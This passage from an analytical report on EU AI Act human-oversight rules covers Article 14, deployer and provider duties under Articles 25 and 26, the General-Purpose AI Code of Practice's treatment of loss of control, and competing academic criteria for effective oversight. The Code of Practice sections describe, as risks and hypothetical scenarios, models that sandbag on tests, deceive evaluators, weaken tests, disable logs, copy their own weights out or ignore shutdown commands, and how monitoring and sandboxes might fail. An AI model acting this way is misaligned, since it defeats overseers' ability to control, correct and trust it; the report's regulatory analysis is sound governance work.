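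Article 14 takes account of the interpretation tools that are available, so it probably does not require an explanation that nobody knows how to produce. A software company can still design its tool to cite the line in the job application behind each claim, so that the recruiter can check the claim without knowing how the model works.

Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter can override a ranking by moving an applicant up the list with one click, but must first know that something is wrong. A recruiter who reads only the model's summary will not notice that it left out a relevant qualification. Overseers can decide not to use the system only if there is another way to do the work. If the retailer has cut its personnel department to the few people needed to approve shortlists, it will not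 have enough staff to read three thousand applications when the tool seems unreliable.

The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A chatbot answering a question can stop mid-sentence without harm. But if the recruitment tool also sends rejections, a recruiter who stops it partway may leave six hundred applicants rejected and four hundred without an answer. The provider has to decide in advance what a safe state would be and design the system to reach it, for instance by having the tool hold every message until someone has checked the complete list. Agents, which a later section covers, make this much harder because they can change many other systems before anyone intervenes.

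The effect of a stop button also depends on who has it. The retailer can stop its own use of the tool, and the software company can stop the tool for all its customers. If the laboratory withdraws the model, it stops every product that depends on it, including any in which a sudden halt is dangerous. Article 14 deals with halting the high-risk system, so the software company must ensure that its product reaches a safe state even when the model becomes unavailable without warning.

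### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check on matches from remote biometric identification. No other part of Article 14 sets a number of overseers or forbids the deployer from acting without their agreement.

A general-purpose model that compares images could be part of such a system, but its generality would cause less trouble here than elsewhere. The output is a single claim, that two images show the same person, and each verifier can check it by looking at the images. By contrast, two readers of a long written assessment might both miss the same omission. The verifiers' errors may still not be independent, because both verifiers start from the match that the system proposes.

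### What the deployer must do

The controls are useful only if the deployer puts suitable people in charge of them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A retailer would not meet this requirement by choosing a junior assistant whose managers would not let them overrule the tool. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice companies point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

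The Digital Omnibus relaxed a more general duty to train staff, in Article 4. Providers and deployers of any AI system must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee a particular level. Article 26 did not change, so a deployer of a high-risk system must still ensure that its overseers are competent.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately notify the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers must inform people when an Annex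 III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

A general-purpose model complicates some of these duties. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those it controls. When the model runs on the laboratory's servers, the laboratory or the software company may hold the records that would explain a bad ranking. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. In a system that accepts free text, a recruiter's instructions to the model arguably count as input data, in which case a badly worded request could put the retailer in breach.

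An organisation can be a deployer without operating the system. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission's final guidelines on the Act's transparency duties link the role to responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, without requiring technical control. Those guidelines concern Article 50, but the Act uses the same definition of a deployer throughout. A retailer that tells a recruitment agency to screen applicants with a particular tool could therefore be a deployer, while one that lets the agency choose its methods would probably not be.

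### When a customer becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways a deployer, distributor or other company can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modify such a system in a way that leaves it high-risk. It can also change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, expressly including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

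Changing a system's intended purpose requires no technical work. Data Protection Report counts using an off-the-shelf or internal generative tool for a high-risk purpose as such a change, along with creating an agent to sift CVs. A retailer's personnel manager who gives a general chatbot a page of selection criteria and all incoming applications could therefore make the retailer a provider, with duties that include conformity assessment, registration and all of Article 14. The Act does not settle whether a recruiter who pastes in a single CV once has changed the system's intended purpose. The Commission's guidelines on Article 25 are to include more detail on such cases.

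The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new one. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must, where relevant, supply technical documentation, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access for testing and validation. These duties correspond closely to the first ability in Article 14(4).

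The original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Combined with the draft guidelines, this exception leaves few general-purpose systems for which a new provider could demand help. If the laboratory does not limit its chatbot's uses, the chatbot is high-risk from the start and the laboratory is responsible, but it owes no help if it excludes high-risk uses. The duty matters mainly for products with a limited purpose and no express ban, such as a customer-service assistant that an employer converts into a recruitment tool.

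### What a model's supplier must agree to in writing

Article 25(4) covers the more common arrangement, in which a software company knowingly builds a high-risk system on a laboratory's model. Their written agreement must provide enough help for the software company to comply fully with the Act, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. Unlike the duty to cooperate with a new provider, Article 25(4) does not list the minimum contents of the agreement.

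The agreement's contents therefore have to follow from the software company's duties. For Article 14, an adequate agreement would cover the model's known failures in comparable tasks, notice before the laboratory changes or withdraws the model, access to logs, and a way to test a new version before the recruiters use it. The laboratory has more bargaining power than most of its customers and may offer them all standard terms. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, which a small company could cite when negotiating.

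Confidentiality could become a point of dispute because Article 25(5) protects trade secrets and intellectual property in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. A software company could argue that a laboratory cannot use secrecy as a reason to withhold what the written agreement must contain. The omission may just be a drafting oversight, and other EU law protects trade secrets in any case. Breaching these supply-chain duties can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Legal 500.

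### When a customer ignores a ban on high-risk use

If the laboratory's terms forbid high-risk use and a customer ignores them, responsibility depends partly on what the laboratory supplied. If the retailer uses the laboratory's own chatbot to rank applicants, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer. The retailer must then design the oversight and carry it out, and the laboratory has no duty to help. This applies only if the ban is genuine. Under the draft guidelines, a laboratory that forbids recruitment use in its terms but promotes it in its advertising is the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

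The law is less clear when the laboratory supplies only the model and a software company breaches the terms by building a recruitment tool on it. The software company is the tool's provider and is responsible for complying with Article 14. However, the exception for a clear ban is in Article 25(2), which concerns the original providers of AI systems. Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement with the supplier of a model, has no such exception.

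Read literally, the duty would require the laboratory to support a use it has forbidden. A more sensible reading is that the duty applies only to a supplier that has agreed to the use, or at least knows of it. On either reading, the software company is in breach, because it has no agreement with the laboratory and would struggle to explain the model's limits to its customers' staff.

The table assumes that the Commission adopts the draft guidelines unchanged.

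| Situation | Provider answerable for Article 14 | Help that the original supplier owes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory markets its chatbot broadly without excluding high-risk uses | Laboratory | None, as it is itself the provider |
| Laboratory consistently excludes such uses, and an employer ranks applicants with the chatbot | Employer | None |
| Employer converts a customer-service product with no express ban | Employer | Documentation, known failures and technical access |
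| Software company builds a recruitment tool on a model with the laboratory's consent | Software company | Whatever the written agreement must specify |
| Software company does so against the laboratory's terms | Software company | Unclear |

An employer that ignores a ban thus takes on duties it has almost no means of fulfilling. It cannot redesign the chatbot's interface or find out how the model fails, so in most cases it can only comply with the law by stopping. Whether it stops depends on someone noticing the problem. The employer may not realise that it has become a provider, in which case it is unlikely to register the system or inform the applicants. The laboratory may be able to see the use on its servers, but Article 25 does not require it to check. Supervision of the converted system would apparently pass from the AI Office to a national authority, because the model and the system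 would no longer have the same provider.

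## How the Code of Practice treats loss of control

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to mitigate that risk, but leaves the method open. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice describes one way to do it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out ten commitments for these providers, with appendices on risks, tests and security measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text with a statement by the chairs, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

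The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign the code.

A company that signs the Code writes two main documents. Its Safety and Security Framework describes how it manages systemic risk across all its models, and a Model Report explains why it considers the risks of a particular model acceptable. To reach that conclusion, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds mitigations and repeats the process. It must complete this process at least once before it places the model on the market, and it must run lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training computation.

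Suppose a laboratory is about to release a model that can write and run software for hours without help, and its engineers will use the model to maintain the laboratory's code.

### A risk that every signatory must assess

Signatories compile their own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and determine which are systemic. They must also assess four specified risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory therefore cannot skip loss of control even if its model has always followed instructions.

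Negotiators disagreed about which risks deserved this status. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension over whether to focus on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as harm to fundamental rights. The final four risks largely reflect the traditional concerns of AI safety research.

The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or switch off a model. It lists several possible causes, including misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares this with the definition in the International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The Code's definition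 is wider because it also covers cases where people still have a clear way to regain control. For example, it covers a model that ignores one stop command in fifty, because its developer can no longer reliably shut it down.

Both definitions concern control over the AI itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also considers what the AI has already done. For AI used inside a company, it defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes to code, infrastructure or evaluations in time to prevent serious harm. For example, a company's engineers might be able to switch off their model at once but not find the faults it had introduced into thousands of files. The Code's wording does not clearly cover that case, because the engineers can still direct, modify and shut down the model.

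### Where oversight counts as a source of risk

An appendix to the Code lists "capabilities to evade human oversight" among the model capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk. It also lists the "level of human oversight", with the degree of model autonomy as an example, among a model's affordances, meaning the features of its configuration and setting that affect what it can do. This second entry concerns arrangements with too few overseers or none. For example, if a customer stops approving each command and lets the laboratory's model run overnight, the level of oversight falls even though the model's capabilities stay the same.

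The laboratory therefore needs to consider how others will use its model. Although the chapter applies to models, not systems, its recitals extend the assessment to software that others may foreseeably integrate the model into. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that other entries in the appendix, including adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems, also closely match the problems that agents pose.

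The appendix has limited legal effect on loss of control because its main purpose is to help signatories identify risks, and loss of control is already on the compulsory list. The entries on oversight matter at the next stage, when a signatory models how the risk could arise and must take account of what it learned during identification. The signatory must therefore consider how much human oversight its model will have, but this part of the Code does not require it to provide any.

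### From scenarios to tests

For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how it might occur. The Code requires the scenarios to be "appropriate" in number and detail but sets no minimum. One scenario for the laboratory might be that the model weakens a test that would have exposed its faults, and the engineer responsible for reviewing the change approves it without reading it.

The company's risk modelling must build on these scenarios, so if a scenario describes the model but leaves out the engineer, the analysis will probably miss the failure of oversight. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* similarly argues that current risk management for the most advanced models pays little attention to the people, tools and procedures around them.

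The tests must be at least state of the art. They must also take account of deception, which Samwald and colleagues define as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition expressly includes evading oversight, for example when a model detects a test and deliberately performs badly ("sandbagging"). The definition depends on the model's behaviour and its effect on others' beliefs, so the laboratory need not show that the model intends to deceive. The word "systematically" excludes occasional mistakes.

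Testers must use techniques that draw out the model's full abilities and minimise the risk that the model deceives them. The company has to give them adequate access, which may include the model's chain of thought, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safety mitigations. That last version is useful because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may otherwise seem unable to carry them out. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

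Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed the process or was on the market before the Code, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by ALLAI, an organisation that took part in the drafting consultations, objects that models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on how, where and by whom they are used. The first exception partly meets this objection, because the company must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. However, a model that deliberately performs badly would look safer in this comparison, so the exception's reliability depends on the company's precautions against deception.

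The Code also does not specify which tests provide good evidence about loss of control. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes this as a practical difficulty with Article 55 and sorts existing safety benchmarks into an index under the four specified risks. The index uses each benchmark item as originally written, reworded with the same intent, and in a scenario where the model acts as an agent. The overall grades on its dashboard range from B+ to F+. The index makes the evidence easier to compare, but a good grade would not establish that a provider had met its duties.

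### Estimates, tiers and the safety margin

The company must estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may express the estimate as numbers, a label such as "moderate", or a position in a matrix, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. For loss of control, a precise percentage would often suggest more knowledge than the company has.

The company then uses risk tiers, which it defines itself, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but for most other systemic risks it may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

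The laboratory could, for example, define a lower tier for models that work unattended for a day but cannot get past its monitoring in tests, and a higher tier for models that sometimes can. Its Framework would have to describe in broad terms which mitigations each tier requires. It would also have to give the date by which the laboratory expects to have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far.

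Tiers based on capability alone give an incomplete picture of loss-of-control risk. If two models are equally able to evade monitoring, the one that tends to do so or works without supervision poses the greater risk. The Code requires tiers to be defined by capabilities and allows them to also include tendencies, risk estimates and other suitable measures. This choice is defensible because capabilities are often easier to test than tendencies, and a model that cannot evade its overseers is less dangerous whatever its tendencies.

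A measurable tier also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or shown how to verify compliance with such a limit. The Code does neither, so although the laboratory can test which tier its model has reached, it still has to judge whether the remaining risk at that tier is tolerable.

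The company must add a safety margin to this judgement. Suppose the laboratory's monitoring software caught 98 of 100 sabotage attempts that testers staged. The margin should account for the fact that the tests may not have brought out the model's full ability, further training may make the model more capable, and someone may circumvent the monitoring or the model may disable it. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but does not set its size.

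### The decision to proceed and the choice of mitigations

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must take measures before it proceeds. These include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary, adding mitigations and repeating the assessment. Deciding whether to proceed resembles the "human in command" form of oversight, in which people decide whether and how to use the technology. Because the rule covers development and use as well as sale, it can also apply to the signatory's own engineers if the Act covers internal use of the model.

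The Code gives eight examples of safety mitigations, including filtering training data, monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access first to a small group of vetted users. Another is offering other companies tools to mitigate the risks, and these tools could include controls for a downstream provider's overseers. The last example covers emerging methods, such as making chain-of-thought reasoning more transparent or preventing a model from undermining its other safeguards. None of the eight expressly requires a person to watch the model, approve its actions or be able to stop it, and software could do all the monitoring and filtering.

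The Code's security measures cover possible threats from the model itself. Its definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by AI models as well as by employees, and includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The laboratory must use a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the model can reach, or another measure that achieves the same protection. A sandbox can give people time to intervene, but it does not ensure that anyone notices a problem.

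### What "appropriate" means

Much of the Code depends on the word "appropriate". The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. If a laboratory asked an engineer to approve ten thousand changes a day, that measure would probably not be suitable, because no one could examine them all.

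"Best practice" and "state of the art" are different standards. Best practice is the set of methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time. The state of the art is the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice. If a university develops a better way to detect sabotage, the method can be state of the art before any provider accepts it. Only a handful of companies provide these models, so best practice could remain weak for some time if none of them invests in human review.

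| Part of the process | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | State of the art |
| Risk scenarios | Appropriate |
| Model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates | At least state of the art |
| Safety margin | Appropriate |
| Safety mitigations | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust against attack |
| Monitoring after release | Appropriate |

The Code sets stricter requirements for measuring risk than for mitigating or monitoring it, and human oversight would mostly take place during mitigation and monitoring. A recital narrows this gap by stating that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Few companies could conclusively rule out loss of control for a highly capable model, so a company would normally have difficulty justifying a less advanced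 method.

Even so, the definition sets no minimum for human oversight. It does not specify how many people must be involved, which actions they must approve, or how quickly they must be able to stop the model. The laboratory could choose human approval of important changes, automated monitoring with human review of suspicious cases, or another method. It could also argue that human review is unnecessary because software catches the same problems. If the AI Office asks, the laboratory must justify its choice of a best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative measure.

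Some of this openness was a late drafting choice. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the final version contains less detail than earlier drafts on what companies should include in their frameworks and relies more on general principles. This lets a company replace an oversight method that stops working without waiting for a new Code, but neither the company nor the AI Office can tell from the text alone whether a particular method is sufficient.

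### Monitoring and reporting after release

Once the model is on the market, the company must keep gathering information about what it can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. This includes monitoring the model in the company's own products. The Code does not expressly require the same monitoring in other companies' products, so the company must monitor the model in its own coding assistant but may know much less about one built by a customer.

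The Code's examples of monitoring methods include examining hidden chains of thought, the written reasoning that a company does not show to outsiders. The company may be the only organisation able to see a warning sign in that reasoning. Companies must take the listed methods into account but do not have to use every one. A later section examines how much a chain of thought reveals about a model's behaviour.

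The company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, that version's chain of thought where one exists, and a version with the fewest safety mitigations. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing, and it may normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These requirements do not apply to "similarly safe or safer" models.

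The AI Office learns about the model mainly through the Model Report. In it, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation, and how it decided to proceed. The company must also describe any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so the AI Office should be able to tell whether one AI model is helping to supervise another.

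The report must also cover material changes in the risk landscape, including information about how well mitigations work. One example is a model's chain of thought becoming less legible to humans, as when a new training method leads the model to reason in abbreviations that the laboratory's engineers cannot follow. The Code does not directly oblige the laboratory to keep the reasoning legible, but the change could undermine the case for proceeding if that case depended on people or software being able to read the reasoning.

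For its most capable models, a company must generally update the report at least every six months. It must update sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that new tools, a new use, an incident or another development has materially undermined its justification. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

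### Who is responsible within the company

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles, and the Code presumes the following arrangement to be sufficient. A board committee or a suitable independent body oversees the company's risk management. Executives in charge of activities such as research and product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management but does not run the activities that may create the risks. A head of internal audit or similar person gives the board assurance that risk management is adequate, with external help where appropriate.

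The Code calls the board committee's task "systemic risk oversight", but this is not human oversight in the sense of Article 14. The committee examines the company's procedures and may never see anything the model produces. For example, if the laboratory's model disabled a log that records its actions, an engineer who noticed and stopped it would be overseeing the model's behaviour. The committee would be overseeing the company when it later asked why only one engineer was on duty.

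Good corporate oversight can make human oversight of the model more effective. Measure 8.2 requires boards to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to those responsible for systemic risk, and human monitoring needs all of these. But a company could fill all four systemic risk roles and still have nobody able to stop the model in time.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

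When a model contributes to a serious incident, the company must send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware of the model's involvement.

| Result of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
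| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's copying of its own weights out of storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the company thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm, and they allow for exceptional circumstances. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

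The Code of Practice sets four deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but none is specific to loss of control. The five-day deadline would apply if a model copied its weights to an outside server, but a model that ignored repeated shutdown commands for an hour without causing harm might not trigger any deadline. Ignoring the commands would probably count as a "near miss", meaning that a serious incident could have occurred but did not. A near miss can require the company to reassess its Framework or update its Model Report, but the update is due only within a "reasonable amount of time". The AI Office could therefore learn of a clear warning sign later than of less informative events that caused harm.

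A further weakness is that the deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, which may take longer if it monitors its model poorly. A recital addresses part of this problem by stating that companies need to keep track of relevant information beforehand, because evidence can disappear before they recognise an incident.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The most serious criticism of this process is that the company whose model creates the risk also sets the tiers and decides what is acceptable. ALLAI argues that commercial actors should not decide which risks to society are acceptable, and that no systemic risk is. It also wants companies that release a model despite such a risk to demonstrate the public benefit.

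ALLAI's view that every systemic risk is unacceptable fits poorly with Article 55, which requires companies to assess and mitigate these risks but does not ban every model that poses one. Its objection to companies deciding which risks are acceptable is stronger, because a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to set its risk tiers so that its next model stays below the tier that would delay release. This is especially troubling for loss of control, because there is less agreement on how to measure it, which makes it harder to show that a tier is too lenient.

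Defenders of the Code point out that companies must set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists this as part of a comprehensive risk-management process. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that predefined criteria stop companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release, and notes that acceptable-risk thresholds had almost never been defined before. Requiring a company to write down its limits is therefore an improvement, even if the company chooses them.

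CSET overstates its argument, however, because a signatory can change its Framework. It must explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. The Code does not expressly require a waiting period between a change to the tiers and the release of a model. A company that relaxed its limits shortly before a release would therefore leave evidence, but the Code would not automatically stop it.

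The company must also justify its limits by explaining in its Framework why the tiers ensure acceptable risk and applying that reasoning to the model in its Model Report. The AI Office must normally receive the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, so ALLAI's claim that the Code requires no model-specific report before deployment is inaccurate. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide without delay an interim report containing its justification. The Code does not require the Office's approval before release.

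The AI Office can challenge a weak justification by requesting more test samples, documentation and reasons, and since August 2026 it has been able to use its enforcement powers. However, companies need to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET regards this as a significant limit on public scrutiny.

The protection that the justifications provide therefore depends largely on the AI Office's expertise. In the statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy, the chairs called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that the Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow developments at the frontier of AI. Even a small team can compare companies' Frameworks and question one with unusually lenient limits. It will have more difficulty if all the companies adopt the same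 weak approach to loss of control, because that approach may then count as best practice. The Office would have to rely on the state of the art instead and show that research supports a better method than any company uses.

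## What makes oversight effective: the competing criteria

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but the Act does not define the word. Researchers in law, psychology, philosophy and computer science have proposed several criteria. Some concern the overseer's position and others the harm prevented, while one critic asks whether the system should be used at all. The same oversight arrangement can therefore meet one criterion and fail another.

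### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power means that the person can change the system or its effects enough to avert the risk. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
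- Epistemic access means that the person knows enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Their knowledge need not be complete.
- Self-control means that the person can decide on an action and carry it out. An exhausted overseer may lack it, as may one whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the power to override in order to discriminate.

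An overseer is effective only if all four conditions hold. Each is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. This makes their account adaptable, but a national authority would still have to set the thresholds.

The conditions match most of the five abilities in Article 14(4). Overriding and stopping the system require causal power and self-control, while understanding it and interpreting its output are forms of epistemic access. The article has little that corresponds to fitting intentions. This omission matters in recruitment, because a personnel manager who oversees the tool for fairness may also have to find the best candidates. These two jobs conflict if correcting an unfair ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

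Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that Article 14 names automation bias but not other psychological problems such as exhaustion or poor motivation. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that a duty to make people aware of it is hard to enforce. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) advises interface designers to make the overseer's work motivating and satisfying, which can make good intentions more likely.

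### Conditions or results

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects the system's mistakes and leaves its good outputs alone, ideally so that the two together do better than either would separately. A recruiter who can take over when an application-ranking tool breaks down may still be poor at noticing a bad ranking while the tool is working.

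The two accounts overlap, since Gaube and colleagues also hold that overseers need usable information and the ability to act. But an overseer can count as effective under one account and not the other. An attentive, well-informed overseer of a system that never errs meets all four of Sterz's conditions but prevents no harm. Another overseer may reject outputs on a hunch and happen to prevent a good deal of harm.

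Judging oversight by its results means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the overseer. A retailer with thousands of applications could attempt this if it settled on what counts as a wrongful rejection. The comparison is nearly useless for loss of control, because the serious harm is rare or has never occurred. In that case it is more practical to check whether the conditions for effective oversight are in place, and to support this with tests in which someone stages a failure to see whether the overseers notice and can stop it.

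It is also hard to prove that the conditions for effective oversight are met. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the ability to override leaves no trace in a system's output and decays when the system works well. A regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but that is poor evidence that the person could intervene. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point is sound, because a year without logged overrides could equally reflect an excellent tool or an inattentive recruiter.

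### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the idea of a human "in" or "on" the loop with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing.

A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but they can prevent, change or override it. The person in the loop works like a gate, and the person on the loop like a switch. A recruitment tool has a gate if it holds every rejection until a recruiter approves it, and a switch if it sends the rejections at five o'clock unless she objects. Baum and Laux see the difference as a change in the person's causal role, whereas a well-known scale of automation places the two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second were only slightly more automated.

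A compulsory signature is a gate even if the person signs without reading. If no signature is required, a person who watches and decides not to intervene makes no causal difference to that output, although she would have stopped a faulty one. Whether a person is a gate or a switch also depends on how one defines the process. The same recruiter may be a switch for the ranking, which the tool produces by itself, and a gate for the invitations, which it cannot send without her.

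Baum and Laux claim that human oversight always means the corrective role. Their overseer is someone systematically prepared to monitor a running process and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. A person who must click "approve" for every decision is not an overseer in that role. On this view, a well-prepared person with a switch may protect applicants better than a gatekeeper who approves everything. Baum and Laux contrast Article 14, which requires effective oversight, with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and so, on its wording, depends on whether a person took part.

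The claim does not quite fit the Act. The provision on automation bias mentions systems that advise people who then decide, and those people are gates. So are the two people who must verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the Act's terms, and they accept that one person can hold both roles. A recruiter can decide on each applicant and also watch for signs that the tool has gone wrong. Their distinction is more useful as design advice, because someone who has to keep a process moving will struggle to question it. Where nobody else can do the job, they recommend an independent overseer at a higher level, or a system that shows where the person's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

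An overseer can also become less independent without any change in role. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, through long use, has learned to judge danger by the system's criteria. The clinician can still override an alert but has become a less independent check. A recruiter who has read thousands of a model's assessments may likewise start looking for the qualities that the model tends to rate highly.

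Requiring human approval may be worthwhile even when it doesn't catch errors. Sterz and colleagues quote the legal scholar Lena Enqvist on the fear that efficiency will come at the expense of "human agency and safety or rights". If oversight should also preserve human agency, it matters that a person decides who gets an interview, even if she decides no better than the tool. Assessing oversight by causal power or by the number of harms prevented doesn't capture that value.

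### When oversight makes a flawed system acceptable

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. The next section compares this claim with experimental results. Green argues that requiring oversight therefore does harm, because it reassures the public and lets agencies adopt systems that they should have improved or rejected.

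One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, when passing sentence. The court relied on the judges' discretion and required a written list of concerns about the tool. It also upheld the sentence under appeal, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can only improve sentences by influencing them, and there is no reason to use one that may only support sentences judges would have reached anyway. He concludes from such cases that any system that needs frequent overrides should be improved, or withdrawn if that fails.

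Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, explaining why it is appropriate for the decision and giving evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. His proposal concerns public bodies, and a retailer has no comparable democratic procedure, but the written justification and its evidence would transfer to companies more easily. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to test overseers before a product goes on sale, but a software company could hardly know that its design permits effective oversight without such tests.

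This proposal is hard to apply to a general-purpose system because the justification concerns a particular decision. A ministry could explain why it wants a model to sort benefit claims and could test its staff on that task, but it could do neither for a chatbot bought for "all office work", because it does not know what the staff will ask.

Institutions can also plan for overseers who are incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies do this by limiting officeholders' terms, dividing their powers and letting courts review their decisions. For AI, similar measures include rotating auditors, so that they do not depend on one client, and giving affected people a way to appeal. But an auditor who moves on every two years may leave just after learning how the system fails. This approach puts more weight than Sterz's on limiting the damage when an overseer fails, and less on finding one with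 the right intentions.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends Green's criticism to marketing. The term, modelled on greenwashing, refers to phrases such as "human in the loop" that make a product seem safe without showing what the person does. The paper advises readers to ask how the person is supposed to affect decisions and whether there is evidence that they do. Law can encourage the practice. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which according to Wilson and colleagues gave companies a reason to claim that a human was involved. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems avoid a similar incentive by giving no credit for having a human make the final decision.

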